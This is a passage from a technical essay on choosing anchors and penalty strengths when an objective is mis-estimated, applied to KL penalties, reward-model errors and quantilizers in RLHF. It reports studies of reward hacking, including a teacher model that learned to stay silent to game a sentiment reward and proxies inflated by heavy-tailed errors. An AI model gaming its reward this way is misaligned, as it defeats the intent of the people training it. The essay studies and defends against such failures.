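All of these remedies require choosing an anchor, a measure of distance from it, and a penalty strength. In the worked example, we could find the best penalty strength because we knew the true optimum. In practice, the decision-maker has to choose all three settings using what they know about the size of the error and the likely position of the optimum.

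### Where to put the anchor

A good anchor is close to the true optimum. The earlier limit on the expected loss under a ridge penalty, ¼‖ε‖‖x* − x0‖, is proportional to the distance between the anchor x0 and the optimum x*. In the worked example, moving the anchor from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) lowers the expected loss at the best λ from 0.0615 to 0.026. The anchor should also not depend on the estimates used in the objective, because it would then share their errors. There are four common choices.

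- Zero requires no information, and it suits regressions in which most variables probably have little effect. It makes sense only if zero means something, such as "no effect" or "no position". Pulling a thermostat setting toward 0°C would be absurd.
- The status quo has a value that people know from experience, and keeping it costs nothing to implement. It can be far from the optimum if circumstances have changed.
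- A simple rule, such as the equal portfolio weights that Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage favors, adds no estimation error of its own. It can still be a bad rule for the problem.
- A trusted model is the usual choice in RLHF, because no simple rule produces sensible text. Developers freeze a copy of the model when reinforcement learning starts, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes, and the copy keeps whatever faults the model had at that point.

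### The anchor as a best guess

Bayesian statistics gives one reason to penalize distance from an anchor. Suppose the decision-maker's initial belief about x* in some direction is normal with mean x0 and standard deviation τ. The unpenalized optimum x̂ is a measurement of x* with standard error σ/h.

1. The precision of a belief or measurement is the inverse of its variance. Here the precisions are 1/τ² for the initial belief and h²/σ² for the measurement.
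2. If the errors are normally distributed, the best guess is the average of x0 and x̂, weighted by precision. It lies a fraction (h²/σ²)/(h²/σ² + 1/τ²) of the way from x0 to x̂.
3. This fraction equals the filter factor h/(h + λ) if λ = σ²/(hτ²).

The anchor is therefore the mean of the initial belief about where the optimum lies, and the penalty strength is proportional to the precision of that belief. Doubling the belief's standard deviation cuts the penalty to a quarter. In ordinary regression, σ² is s²h, where s² is the noise variance of the observations. The formula then gives λ = s²/τ² in every direction, which is a ridge penalty.

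The optimal policy in RLHF, which is proportional to π0(y)exp(r(y)/β), also looks like Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the initial belief. But applying this analogy to an uncertain reward has an odd result. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that it replaces a normally distributed score with mean μ and variance σ² by μ + σ²/(2β), so the policy would favor responses because their scores are uncertain. Averaging the objective over the possible rewards doesn't have this effect. Expected reward is linear in the scores, so only their means matter, as Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) point out in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

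### The anchor as a safe point

A second justification considers the worst-case error instead of averaging over errors. If an adversary can change the slope of the objective by any vector of length up to ρ, the most harmful change points back toward the anchor and lowers the gain from moving to x by ρ‖x − x0‖. The best choice in the worst case therefore maximizes Û(x) − ρ‖x − x0‖.

This penalty grows with the distance rather than its square, and it has a stronger guarantee than the remedies described so far. Staying at the anchor has a worst-case gain of zero, so the chosen point has a worst-case gain of at least zero. The choice therefore can't be worse than the anchor if the slope error is no longer than ρ. In the worked example with slope errors of −0.3 and ρ = 0.42, the choice is (0.93, −0.38), with a true gain of 4.93 out of a possible 5.05. The guarantee covers only the total gain,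 and here the move in the flat direction alone lowers the true value by 0.05.

El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) developed this interpretation for least squares with an uncertain table of predictors A. If the error in A can be any matrix of size up to ρ, the worst-case prediction error for coefficients x is ‖Ax − y‖ + ρ‖x‖. The anchor is zero because errors in the predictors have no effect when all coefficients are zero. An ordinary ridge penalty corresponds to an adversary who may change the slope by any amount δ, with ‖δ‖²/(2λ) subtracted from the resulting increase in the objective.

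The same idea works for policies. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) and *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) connect penalties on the policy with uncertainty about the reward. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* derives the errors that a KL penalty covers. In the notation used here, the proxy may overrate each response by an amount Δ(y), positive or negative, as long as

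Σ π0(y)exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1.

For every such error, the expected true reward is at least as high as the penalized proxy objective. The proxy can greatly overrate only rare responses, and it must underrate other responses to compensate.

In the three-response example, the proxy overrates the invented source by 10 and scores the others correctly. At β = 3 the sum is 1.03, just outside the limit. Subtracting 0.08 from every error brings it to 1. This doesn't change the policy, but it lowers the guaranteed true reward by the same amount, from 0.128 to 0.048. The actual true reward is 0.107. At β = 1 the required subtraction is 3.14, and the guarantee drops to −2.86. So the KL penalty protects against errors in the reward, but nobody can tell whether a given β is strong enough without knowing roughly how large those errors are.

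### A different penalty in each direction

The ridge penalty uses one λ for all directions, although each direction has its own ideal strength. With D = x* − x0 and filter factor f, the earlier formula gives an expected loss in one direction of ½h((1 − f)²D² + f²σ²/h²). This is lowest at f = h²D²/(h²D² + σ²), which corresponds to a penalty of λ = σ²/(hD²).

This is the Bayesian formula with the actual squared distance in place of its expected value. If σ and D are the same in every direction, as in the worked example, the ideal penalty is heavier where the curvature is lower.

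The right pattern depends on how the slope error varies with the curvature. The table assumes that D is the same in every direction.

| Standard deviation of the slope error | Ideal penalty strength | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same in every direction | Proportional to 1/h | The worked example |
| Proportional to √h | The same in every direction | Ordinary regression |
| Proportional to h | Proportional to h | The unpenalized optimum is equally uncertain in every direction |

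In the last case, the best remedy shortens the whole move by the same fraction, as Levenberg's variant with a multiplied diagonal does.

In the worked example, the expected loss is 0.0615 with the best common penalty, 0.0545 if the decision-maker drops the flat direction, and 0.0495 with the ideal penalty in each direction. These differences are small compared with the expected loss of 0.4545 without any penalty.

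The ideal penalties also require knowing D. One could estimate h²D² in each direction as the squared estimated slope minus σ², or zero if that is negative. With normally distributed errors, the expected loss in the example would then be about 0.19, three times that of the best common penalty. The estimated slope in the flat direction is too noisy for us to tell how far to trust it. A safer method is to guess one typical distance τ for all directions and set λ = σ²/(hτ²). A guess of 1, which is correct here, gives the ideal expected loss of 0.0495. A guess of 0.5 gives 0.052, and a guess of 2 gives 0.071.

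Straight-line distance also depends on the units of measurement. If we measure the second good in units ten times larger, the same λ penalizes a given change in that good only a hundredth as much. At λ = 0.41, this raises the expected loss from 0.06 to 0.43. KL divergence avoids this problem because it depends only on the probabilities.

A KL penalty can also vary within a response. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) multiplies the penalty on each token by the old model's confidence, raised to a power, so that the penalty nearly vanishes where the old model was unsure. This fits the formula if the best policy is likely to differ most from the old one at those tokens. In one test, exponents between 10 and 500 did slightly better than a standard KL penalty, though with wide error margins, and an exponent of 10,000 did much worse. The exponents had to be this high because the model was extremely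 confident about most tokens, so other models may need very different values.

### Setting the strength from the data

*Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) classifies the rules for choosing λ by whether they use only the size of the error, only the data, or both. The earlier rule λ = ‖ε‖/‖x* − x0‖ needs no data, but it needs the size of the error and a guess of the distance to the optimum.

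The discrepancy principle chooses the penalty strength λ using the data and the size of the error. Suppose a regression has 100 observations, each with noise of standard deviation 2. The noise vector then has a length of about 20, so even the true coefficients would miss the observations by about that much. A smaller miss would mean the solution was fitting noise. The analyst starts with a large λ and lowers it step by step until the miss falls to a threshold slightly above 20. This tends to make the penalty too strong, because any fitted solution absorbs some noise. For example, an unbiased fit with 20 free coefficients would miss by only about 18.

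The L-curve method chooses λ from the data alone. The analyst solves the problem for many values of λ and plots the size of the solution against the size of the residual, both on logarithmic scales. The curve often looks like an L because, as λ falls, the fit first improves a lot while the solution grows little, and then the solution grows quickly while the fit hardly improves. The analyst picks the λ at the corner. One version picks the λ that minimizes the product of the two sizes, so the analyst doesn't have to judge the corner by eye.

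Generalized cross-validation also needs only the data. Ordinary cross-validation leaves out one observation at a time, fits the model to the rest, and checks how well it predicts the missing one. The generalized version approximates the average result without refitting the model. It picks the λ that minimizes

n × (squared length of the miss)/(n − k)²,

where n is the number of observations and k is the sum of the filter factors. This sum acts as the effective number of coefficients. In the worked example, it falls from 2 without a penalty to 1.16 at λ = 0.41. The method assumes that the errors in different observations are independent and equally large, but it doesn't require knowing how large.

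### Why the data alone may not be enough

Bakushinskii proved in 1985 that a rule for choosing the regularization strength from the data alone can't be reliable for every ill-posed problem. A rule is reliable if its solution approaches the true one as the noise shrinks to zero, whatever form the noise takes. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* gives a short proof.

1. Suppose such a rule exists, and apply it to data that happen to be exact. The rule has no information about the noise, so it must return the exact solution for these data.
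2. The same data could also be a slightly noisy version of other exact data nearby. As the two sets of data get closer, the rule's answer must approach the solution for the other set.
3. The exact solutions for nearby data must therefore be close together. But in an ill-posed problem they can be far apart, so no such rule exists.

The worked example has the same ambiguity. An estimated slope of 0.4 in the flat direction could be a true slope of 0.4 with no error, which would make the best choice 4, or a true slope of 0.1 with an error of 0.3, which would make the best choice 1.

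The theorem is about the worst case, and it has important exceptions. It doesn't apply to problems with a fixed, finite number of unknowns, where even the unpenalized solution becomes exact as the noise vanishes, though this helps little when the noise stays large. Becker's *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskiĭ veto* (2010) shows that the theorem doesn't carry over to random noise in general, because whether it holds depends on which probability distributions are possible. *Hanke-Raus heuristic rule for variational regularization in Banach spaces* (2016) obtains convergence by adding a condition on the noise.

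Data-only rules are also popular because they often work, as *Heuristic Parameter Choice Rules for Tikhonov Regularisation with Weakly Bounded Noise* (2018) notes. A typical inverse problem involves smoothing, such as blurring a photograph. Random noise is rough, unlike anything blurring could produce, so a rule can estimate the noise level from the data. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) likewise says these rules often work when no exact solution could have produced the noisy data.

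Errors in a learned reward are often of the less favorable kind. If raters consistently overrate long answers, their ratings look just like those of people who really benefit from long answers, so cross-validation can't distinguish the two. The theorem doesn't directly cover this case, since these errors don't shrink to zero, but the difficulty is the same. Developers can't work out β from the proxy reward and its training data alone. They also need information such as a limit on the proxy's error or a small set of more careful ratings.

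### Adjusting β to reach a KL target

Ziegler and colleagues (2019) chose a target for the KL divergence instead of choosing β directly. After each batch of training, their algorithm measures the divergence and calculates the percentage by which it differs from the target, capped at 20% in either direction. It then changes β by a tenth of that percentage, so β can change by at most 2% per batch, rising if the policy is too far from the reference and falling if it is too close.

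The adjustment itself needs only the measured divergence, and it makes the scale of the reward irrelevant. In the three-response example, a target of 0.010 nats leads to β = 3. If developers doubled every score, β would settle at 6 and the policy would be the same. With a fixed β, doubling the scores would have the same effect as halving the penalty.

However, the target is as hard to choose as β. Gao and colleagues found that the divergence at which the true reward peaks depends on the size of the proxy reward model and the optimization method, so a target that worked for one system may not suit another. Developers with a limited budget for careful ratings could train several policies with different targets, have people rate a sample of responses from each, and keep the one with the highest ratings.

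### Stopping when the proxy rises too slowly

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule from a limit on how wrong the proxy reward can be. The expected reward is linear in the policy's occupancy measure, so every reward function has a direction of steepest increase. The angle between the directions for the proxy and true rewards measures how much the two rewards disagree. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies identically.

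Suppose we know that this angle is at most θ, which is below 90 degrees. The rule then follows in three steps.

1. If a training step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, the proxy reward rises at cos φ times its maximum rate per unit of distance.
2. The step makes an angle of at most φ + θ with the true reward's direction. The true reward therefore can't fall if φ + θ is at most 90 degrees.
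3. This is the same as requiring cos φ to be at least sin θ. Training should stop when the proxy's rate of increase drops below sin θ times the maximum.

If θ is 30 degrees, training can continue as long as the proxy rises at no less than half its maximum rate. If the proxy's rate of increase falls throughout training, the rule also gives the policy on the training path with the highest worst-case true reward.

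Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule and in none with it. But the rule often stops optimization while the true reward is still rising, because it guards against every reward function within the angle θ. Stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The losses were smaller when the angle was small.

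Overestimating θ makes the rule stop sooner than necessary but keeps it safe, while underestimating θ can give a result as bad as optimizing without a stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert evaluations of the true reward. The rule also requires the occupancy measure, which is hard to estimate in large environments.

The angle can be too strict a measure when one error affects a rare response. In the three-response example, the angle between the proxy and the true reward is about 160 degrees, because the angle gives the invented source the same weight as the common answers. No step is safe in the worst case at that angle, so the policy would have to stay at the reference. With a KL penalty at β = 3, the policy still improves slightly, because the penalty accounts for how rare the invented source is.

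### Using measured uncertainty in the reward

Several recent methods train reward models that output an uncertainty estimate with each score, or train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. Hahami and colleagues propose a pessimistic version of the formula that inflated uncertain scores. For each score, an adversary chooses the distribution that minimizes the expected reward plus β times its KL divergence from the estimated distribution. The corrected score is this minimum, which equals −β log of the average of exp(−r/β) over the estimated distribution, or μ − σ²/(2β) if that distribution is normal.

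Suppose half of the reward models in the three-response example give the invented source a score of 0 and the other half give it 10. The average is still 5, which at β = 1 led to a true reward of −0.36. The corrected score is 0.69, which raises the true reward to 0.22. The simpler formula for normal uncertainty would give −7.5, lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the simpler formula as a default for small groups of models, because they provide too little information about the shape of the distribution.

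This correction takes β as given and sets the weight on uncertainty to 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues describe this choice of weight as a simplification, since the right amount of pessimism may differ from the right KL penalty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) also subtracts an uncertainty penalty alongside the KL penalty, but with a separate weight that developers have to tune.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead multiplies each response's advantage by the ratio of signal variance to total variance (signal plus noise). This ratio has the same form as the ideal fraction derived above, f = h²D²/(h²D² + σ²), with measured variances in place of the unknown ones. This method comes closest to setting the strength directly from the uncertainty.

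All of these methods depend on the reported uncertainty being accurate. If every reward model gives the invented source a score of 5, their scores don't differ, so the correction is zero.

Wang and colleagues use the distance from the reference policy as a sign of uncertainty about the proxy. They let an adversary change the proxy's scores within a budget equal to a fixed amount plus a multiple of the measured KL divergence, so the allowed error grows as the policy moves away from the reference. Their method minimizes the worst-case regret, which is the gap in score between the policy and the best policy under the altered scores. They argue that maximizing the worst-case reward is too cautious.

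In their experiments, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, as in the work of Gao and colleagues. The true reward peaked at 1.43 during training with this method, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for maximizing the worst-case reward. But a developer who can't measure the true reward wouldn't know when it had peaked, and someone still has to choose the fixed amount and the multiple.

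The method also has a different anchor. As the budget grows, its theoretical solution approaches a policy that gives every possible response the same probability. In the three-response example, that policy would invent a source a third of the time. In practice, the algorithm starts from the initial model and uses only responses the current policy produces, so it may never come near this limit. Still, unlike a larger β, a larger budget doesn't pull the policy back toward the reference.

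## When staying close does not limit the damage

The guarantees so far depend on assumptions about the error, the anchor and the measure of distance. If one of them is false, a policy can stay close to its reference and still gain nothing or do serious harm.

### Errors with heavy tails

The earlier limit on how far the true reward can fall under a KL penalty doesn't hold if errors can be arbitrarily large. The outcome then depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls with its size. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. Power laws such as t⁻³ are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

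*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any chosen level of proxy reward and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy reaches that reward at that divergence.

1. Pick a high threshold t and a constant c. Multiply the probabilities of all responses that score above t by a common factor, so that they add up to c/t, and scale the other probabilities down to make room.
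2. The favored responses each score more than t, so they raise the expected proxy reward by about c or more.
3. If these responses had a total probability of p under the reference, the divergence is about (c/t) log(c/(tp)), which is less than (c/t) log(1/p).
4. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t. The divergence therefore goes to zero as t rises, while the gain stays at c or above.

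The table shows the divergence for c = 10, a gain of at least about 10 points.

| Threshold t | New probability of scores above t | KL if the tail is t⁻³ (nats) | KL if the tail is e⁻ᵗ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

With the power law, the divergence needed for the same gain shrinks as the threshold t rises. With the exponential tail it stays at about 10 nats, and with a normal tail it would grow with t.

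If the true reward is light-tailed in both directions, a divergence this small hardly changes its average, so the whole gain in proxy reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the true reward just stays about the same. The outcome is worse if the true reward has a heavy negative tail, for example because rare responses cause enormous losses. Applying the same construction to those losses gives policies with a tiny divergence and an arbitrarily low true reward.

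The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the reward and the divergence are more likely to both keep growing. They are more worried about systems that hold the divergence at a fixed target. In these systems, a policy can raise its proxy reward only by making its rare exploits more extreme, which requires either fewer exploits or lower quality elsewhere. Once extreme scores dominate the average proxy reward, lower quality elsewhere reduces that average less. This argument is informal and concerns a toy model.

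### Light tails and independent errors

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

The reason is that the factor exp(r(y)/β) in the optimal policy equals exp(u(y)/β) times exp(e(y)/β). If the error e is independent of the true reward u, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of u. The policy therefore achieves the same true reward as one trained on u with the same β, provided the tails are thin enough for the formula to apply. The error only adds to the divergence, accounting for half of the total if u and e are normal with equal variance.

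Independence is a strong assumption, and light tails don't help much without it. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy equals the true reward outside the range from −1 to 1, and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 inside it. The error averages zero at every level of true reward. But the highest proxy scores nearly all come from the noisy range, so the true reward approaches 1 as selection gets stricter, instead of rising without limit.

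The true reward can also fall. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers normally distributed scores for correct and wrong answers. If correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, increasing n in best-of-n sampling first helps and then hurts. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

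n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, this is about 3,000 draws. If the second standard deviation is 1.5, it is only 7.

Majka and El-Mhamdi studied more general forms of dependence between the true reward and the error. If the two are jointly normal and the true reward varies more, selecting on the proxy still raises the true reward, whatever their correlation. In another of their examples, large, heavy-tailed errors tend to occur where the true reward is low. Stricter selection then drives the true reward to its minimum, and the drop is faster when the error's tail is lighter. So the harm doesn't depend only on how heavy the tail is.

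### What the tails of reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues measured the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller model with 1.4 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were approximately normal, as were Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

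Sampling can't reveal responses much rarer than one in 16,000, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats, for a gain of less than 0.03 points. The theorem requires large gains with little divergence.

These results suggest light tails, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. It also measured only the proxy reward, which is the sum of the true reward and the error. In unusual cases, both can be heavy-tailed while their sum isn't. Light tails also don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the error in those experiments probably depended on the true reward, and conclude that KL penalties alone can't explain the success of RLHF so far.

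Later work shows that a test can easily miss a heavy tail by stopping too soon. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated best-of-n sampling with up to 512 draws and several kinds of error. Normal errors never caused a downturn in the true reward, but errors from Student's t-distribution, whose tail is a power law t^(−ν), caused one in every test with ν between 2.5 and 6. With ν = 30, the true reward was still rising at 512 draws, although the theory predicts an eventual downturn.

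*Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the tail separately for each prompt, using rewards with a maximum of 1. A "heavy" tail there means many responses score close to the maximum. This is a property of the proxy, so it doesn't show whether those high scores are errors.

If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true reward, even a very accurate proxy allows only mild selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selection can be counterproductive when it keeps a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward. This threshold is about half of the options for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

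Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue from results like these that nobody can tell in advance where optimization turns harmful. They call for a principled limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI systems. They assume that nobody has a mathematical description of the error. But a known bound on the error, such as the maximum angle in Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, gives a safe stopping point. Without such a bound, it is also hard to say where the limit they call for should be.

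### Limiting the scores or the probability ratio

Capping the scores removes the heavy tail. If no response can score above 10, raising some responses to a combined probability of 0.01 adds at most 0.1 to the expected reward from scores above zero. Developers of systems that play Atari games already clip changes in score to between −1 and 1. The cap must apply to each score. Applying a bounded function to the average makes the problem worse, because the policy then has little to gain from more reward and does best by reducing the divergence almost to zero, with no improvement in true reward.

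Capping the reward isn't always appropriate. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, for which rare, very large gains and losses are real. A cap would remove the system's incentive to avoid the largest losses.

Another remedy is to change the measure of distance. For the power law in the first row of the table above, the chi-squared divergence would be about 100,000, compared with a KL divergence of 0.15. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, at any fixed value of the related Rényi divergences, the gain in proxy reward stays finite if the tail falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. This condition covers many heavy tails, but not power laws.

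The strictest version limits the ratio of each response's probability to its reference probability. *New paper* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2015) describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for a "quantilizer", which ranks the possible actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference distribution. This limits the expected harm.

1. An action in the top fraction has its reference probability divided by q, and all other actions have a probability of zero. So π(y) is at most π0(y)/q for every action.
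2. Let k(y) be the harm from action y that the proxy doesn't count, with k(y) never negative. The expected harm is Σ π(y)k(y).
3. Replacing π(y) with the larger π0(y)/q can't lower this sum. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the reference policy's, Σ π0(y)k(y)/q.

In the three-response example, the only uncounted harm is the 10 points by which the proxy overrates the invented source.

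| q | Vague | Good | Invented source | Expected harm | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference) | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.094 |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.198 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.188 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.1 | 0.940 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.400 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | −5 |

The harm equals the limit in every row because the invented source always has the highest score. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 is 2.3 nats from the reference and has a true reward of 0.94. The KL-penalized policy at β = 1 is closer, at 0.49 nats, but its true reward is −0.36. The example suits quantilizers because the bad answer is rare and good answers fill the rest of the top tenth, but a quantilizer with q = 0.001 no longer protects against the bad answer.

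The quantilizer's guarantee depends on how safe the reference policy is. If the reference causes a disaster once in a thousand decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 may cause it every time. The average harm under the reference must also be small without being offset by benefits the proxy misses. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee disappears if the proxy can underrate actions without limit. Suppose the proxy misses a harm of 1,000 from one rare action and a benefit of 1,000 from another, equally rare action. These average to zero under the reference, but the quantilizer may pick only the harmful action. When the proxy can underrate actions without limit, imitating the reference is the only strategy with a guarantee.

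The limit also weakens over long sequences of decisions. If a policy applies q = 0.1 separately to each of ten decisions, a particular sequence of ten can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. Applying the limit once to whole sequences avoids this, but gives the policy less freedom at each step.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards, such as making a simulated robot hop forward by rewarding it for leaning forward. Quantilizers earned a higher true reward than full optimization in all three. Compared with imitating human players, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two was the only task for which the theoretical guarantee held. The quantilizers were trained on samples of human play and only approximated the intended distribution, which may partly explain these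 results.

Best-of-n sampling also limits the ratio. A response can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, so its probability is at most n times its reference probability. Uncounted harm is therefore at most n times the reference's, however heavy the tails are.

### A reference policy learned by imitation

All these limits are relative to the reference policy. In RLHF, that policy is a model trained to predict what people would write, so it only approximates the human behavior that developers trust.

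Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that KL divergence has no triangle inequality, so two policies can each be close to a third and still be infinitely far apart. Suppose a careful employee never reveals a customer's password, but a model that imitates the employee reveals it 1% of the time. The employee's divergence from the model is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the employee. Reinforcement learning can then raise the probability of revealing the password from 1% to certainty with a divergence from the model of only 4.6 nats.

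A good imitator has to assign some probability to behavior it has never seen, because it can't be sure what the person it imitates would do in a new situation. Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives simpler ones more weight.

1. For any hypothesis about the person, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs, and then predicts behavior that maximizes the proxy reward.
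2. Until the event occurs, the data can't favor either hypothesis over the other. The second keeps its initial share of the weight, which is small only if the event or the proxy takes long to describe.
3. If the extra description takes 20 bits, the imitator gives proxy-maximizing behavior a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. A policy can switch to that behavior for at most 14 nats, and it pays this only once.

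More training data makes simple events that have never happened before harder to find, but this protection grows extremely slowly. The ideal imitator can't be computed, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to real language models.

To test the idea, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. They limited its divergence from the reference policy, the base model Mixtral 8x7B, to either 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. The teachers learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing too, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more exchanges.

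Most of the divergence came early in the conversation, while the teacher was establishing the silence. Silences were no less frequent in longer conversations, even though the same limit allowed less divergence per token. GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's teaching to the 10-nat teacher's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat teacher's in 89%.

A limit of 10 nats allows a policy to make an outcome certain even if its probability under the reference is only one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent like this, so the policy was probably further from human behavior than from the base model. However, they did not directly measure its distance from real teachers. The experiment shows that a policy can exploit simple behavior that the base model gives some probability, but it doesn't confirm the theory's assumption that such behavior is simple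 because it maximizes reward.

The proposed alternative is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every hypothesis about the person that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one hypothesis gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The imitator uses 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and asks a human for help with the remaining probability of 0.1. If one of the plausible hypotheses is correct, no action is more likely under the imitator than under the person. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person.

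Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently for a language model. A group of models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the group may omit an important possibility. The method also needs people to answer its requests for help, though the requests should become rarer over time.

### Attributes that the objective leaves out

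Sometimes the objective is wrong because it leaves out something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who values several attributes of the world that all draw on shared resources. The proxy rewards only some of these attributes. Lowering an omitted attribute frees resources for the rewarded ones, so an optimizer that reaches a final state leaves every omitted attribute at its minimum.

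In their example, a recommendation system affects ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a true value of 16, and the proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality. If the system shifts resources evenly from the last two attributes to the first two, the true value rises to its maximum of 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5). Optimizing the proxy further leads to (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), where the true value is 14.1, lower than at the start.

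If omitted attributes can fall indefinitely, so can the true value. Suppose two attributes have levels that sum to at most zero, and a level of s is worth 1 − e⁻ˢ. Starting with both at zero, moving five units from the omitted attribute to the measured one gains 0.99 on the measured attribute and loses 147 on the omitted one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens for every fixed proxy that omits something, if going far enough in any direction is either impossible or very bad and the omitted attributes can fall far enough. The theorem describes where optimization ends up, but not how long the true value rises first.

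An anchor helps if the distance measure covers the omitted attributes. Omitting an attribute is a slope error because the proxy's slope is zero where the true slope is positive, so the earlier limits for trust regions apply. The table shows the recommendation example with a quadratic penalty on the distance from (1, 1, 7, 7), assuming no attribute can fall below zero.

| Penalty strength λ | True value, distance covers all four | True value, distance covers only the measured two |
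|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17.9 | 14.1 |
| 1/6 | 20.0 | 14.0 to 16.0 |
| 1/3 | 19.3 | 8.0 to 19.7 |

With the narrower distance measure, a stronger penalty can even make the result worse. At λ = 1/3, the measured attributes stop at 4, which leaves some resources unused, but neither the proxy nor the penalty favors keeping diversity or well-being above zero.

A KL penalty measures changes in what a model writes, and so only indirectly measures the effects on people. If 10% of the reference policy's answers are flattering, raising that share to 80% can increase the KL divergence by only 1.4 nats, whatever the effect on readers.

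Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider keeping the omitted attributes constant. Any gain in the proxy is then a true gain, but in the recommendation example there is nothing to gain, because diversity and well-being already take up nearly all the resources. They acknowledge that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult.

The other solution is to update the proxy as conditions change. People regularly check which attributes would add the most value per unit of resources and have the system optimize those. At (1, 1, 7, 7), these are ad revenue and engagement. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four are equal, so the optimization should stop. This guarantees improvement only if the system moves slowly between checks and doesn't lower omitted attributes needlessly. Otherwise, the best worst-case strategy is to switch it off immediately. The people checking also have to judge the value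 of every attribute, including those, like well-being, that were too hard to measure for the original objective.

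## What the remedies cost

A remedy can work as intended and still miss most of the available gain. In the flat direction of the worked example, optimizing without a penalty has an expected loss of 0.45, and the best penalty for that direction lowers it to 0.045. Staying at the anchor has an expected loss of 0.05, so the decision-maker could have achieved nearly all of this reduction by doing nothing. The penalized move improves on the anchor by 0.005, a tenth of the available gain.

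### Counting the forgone gain

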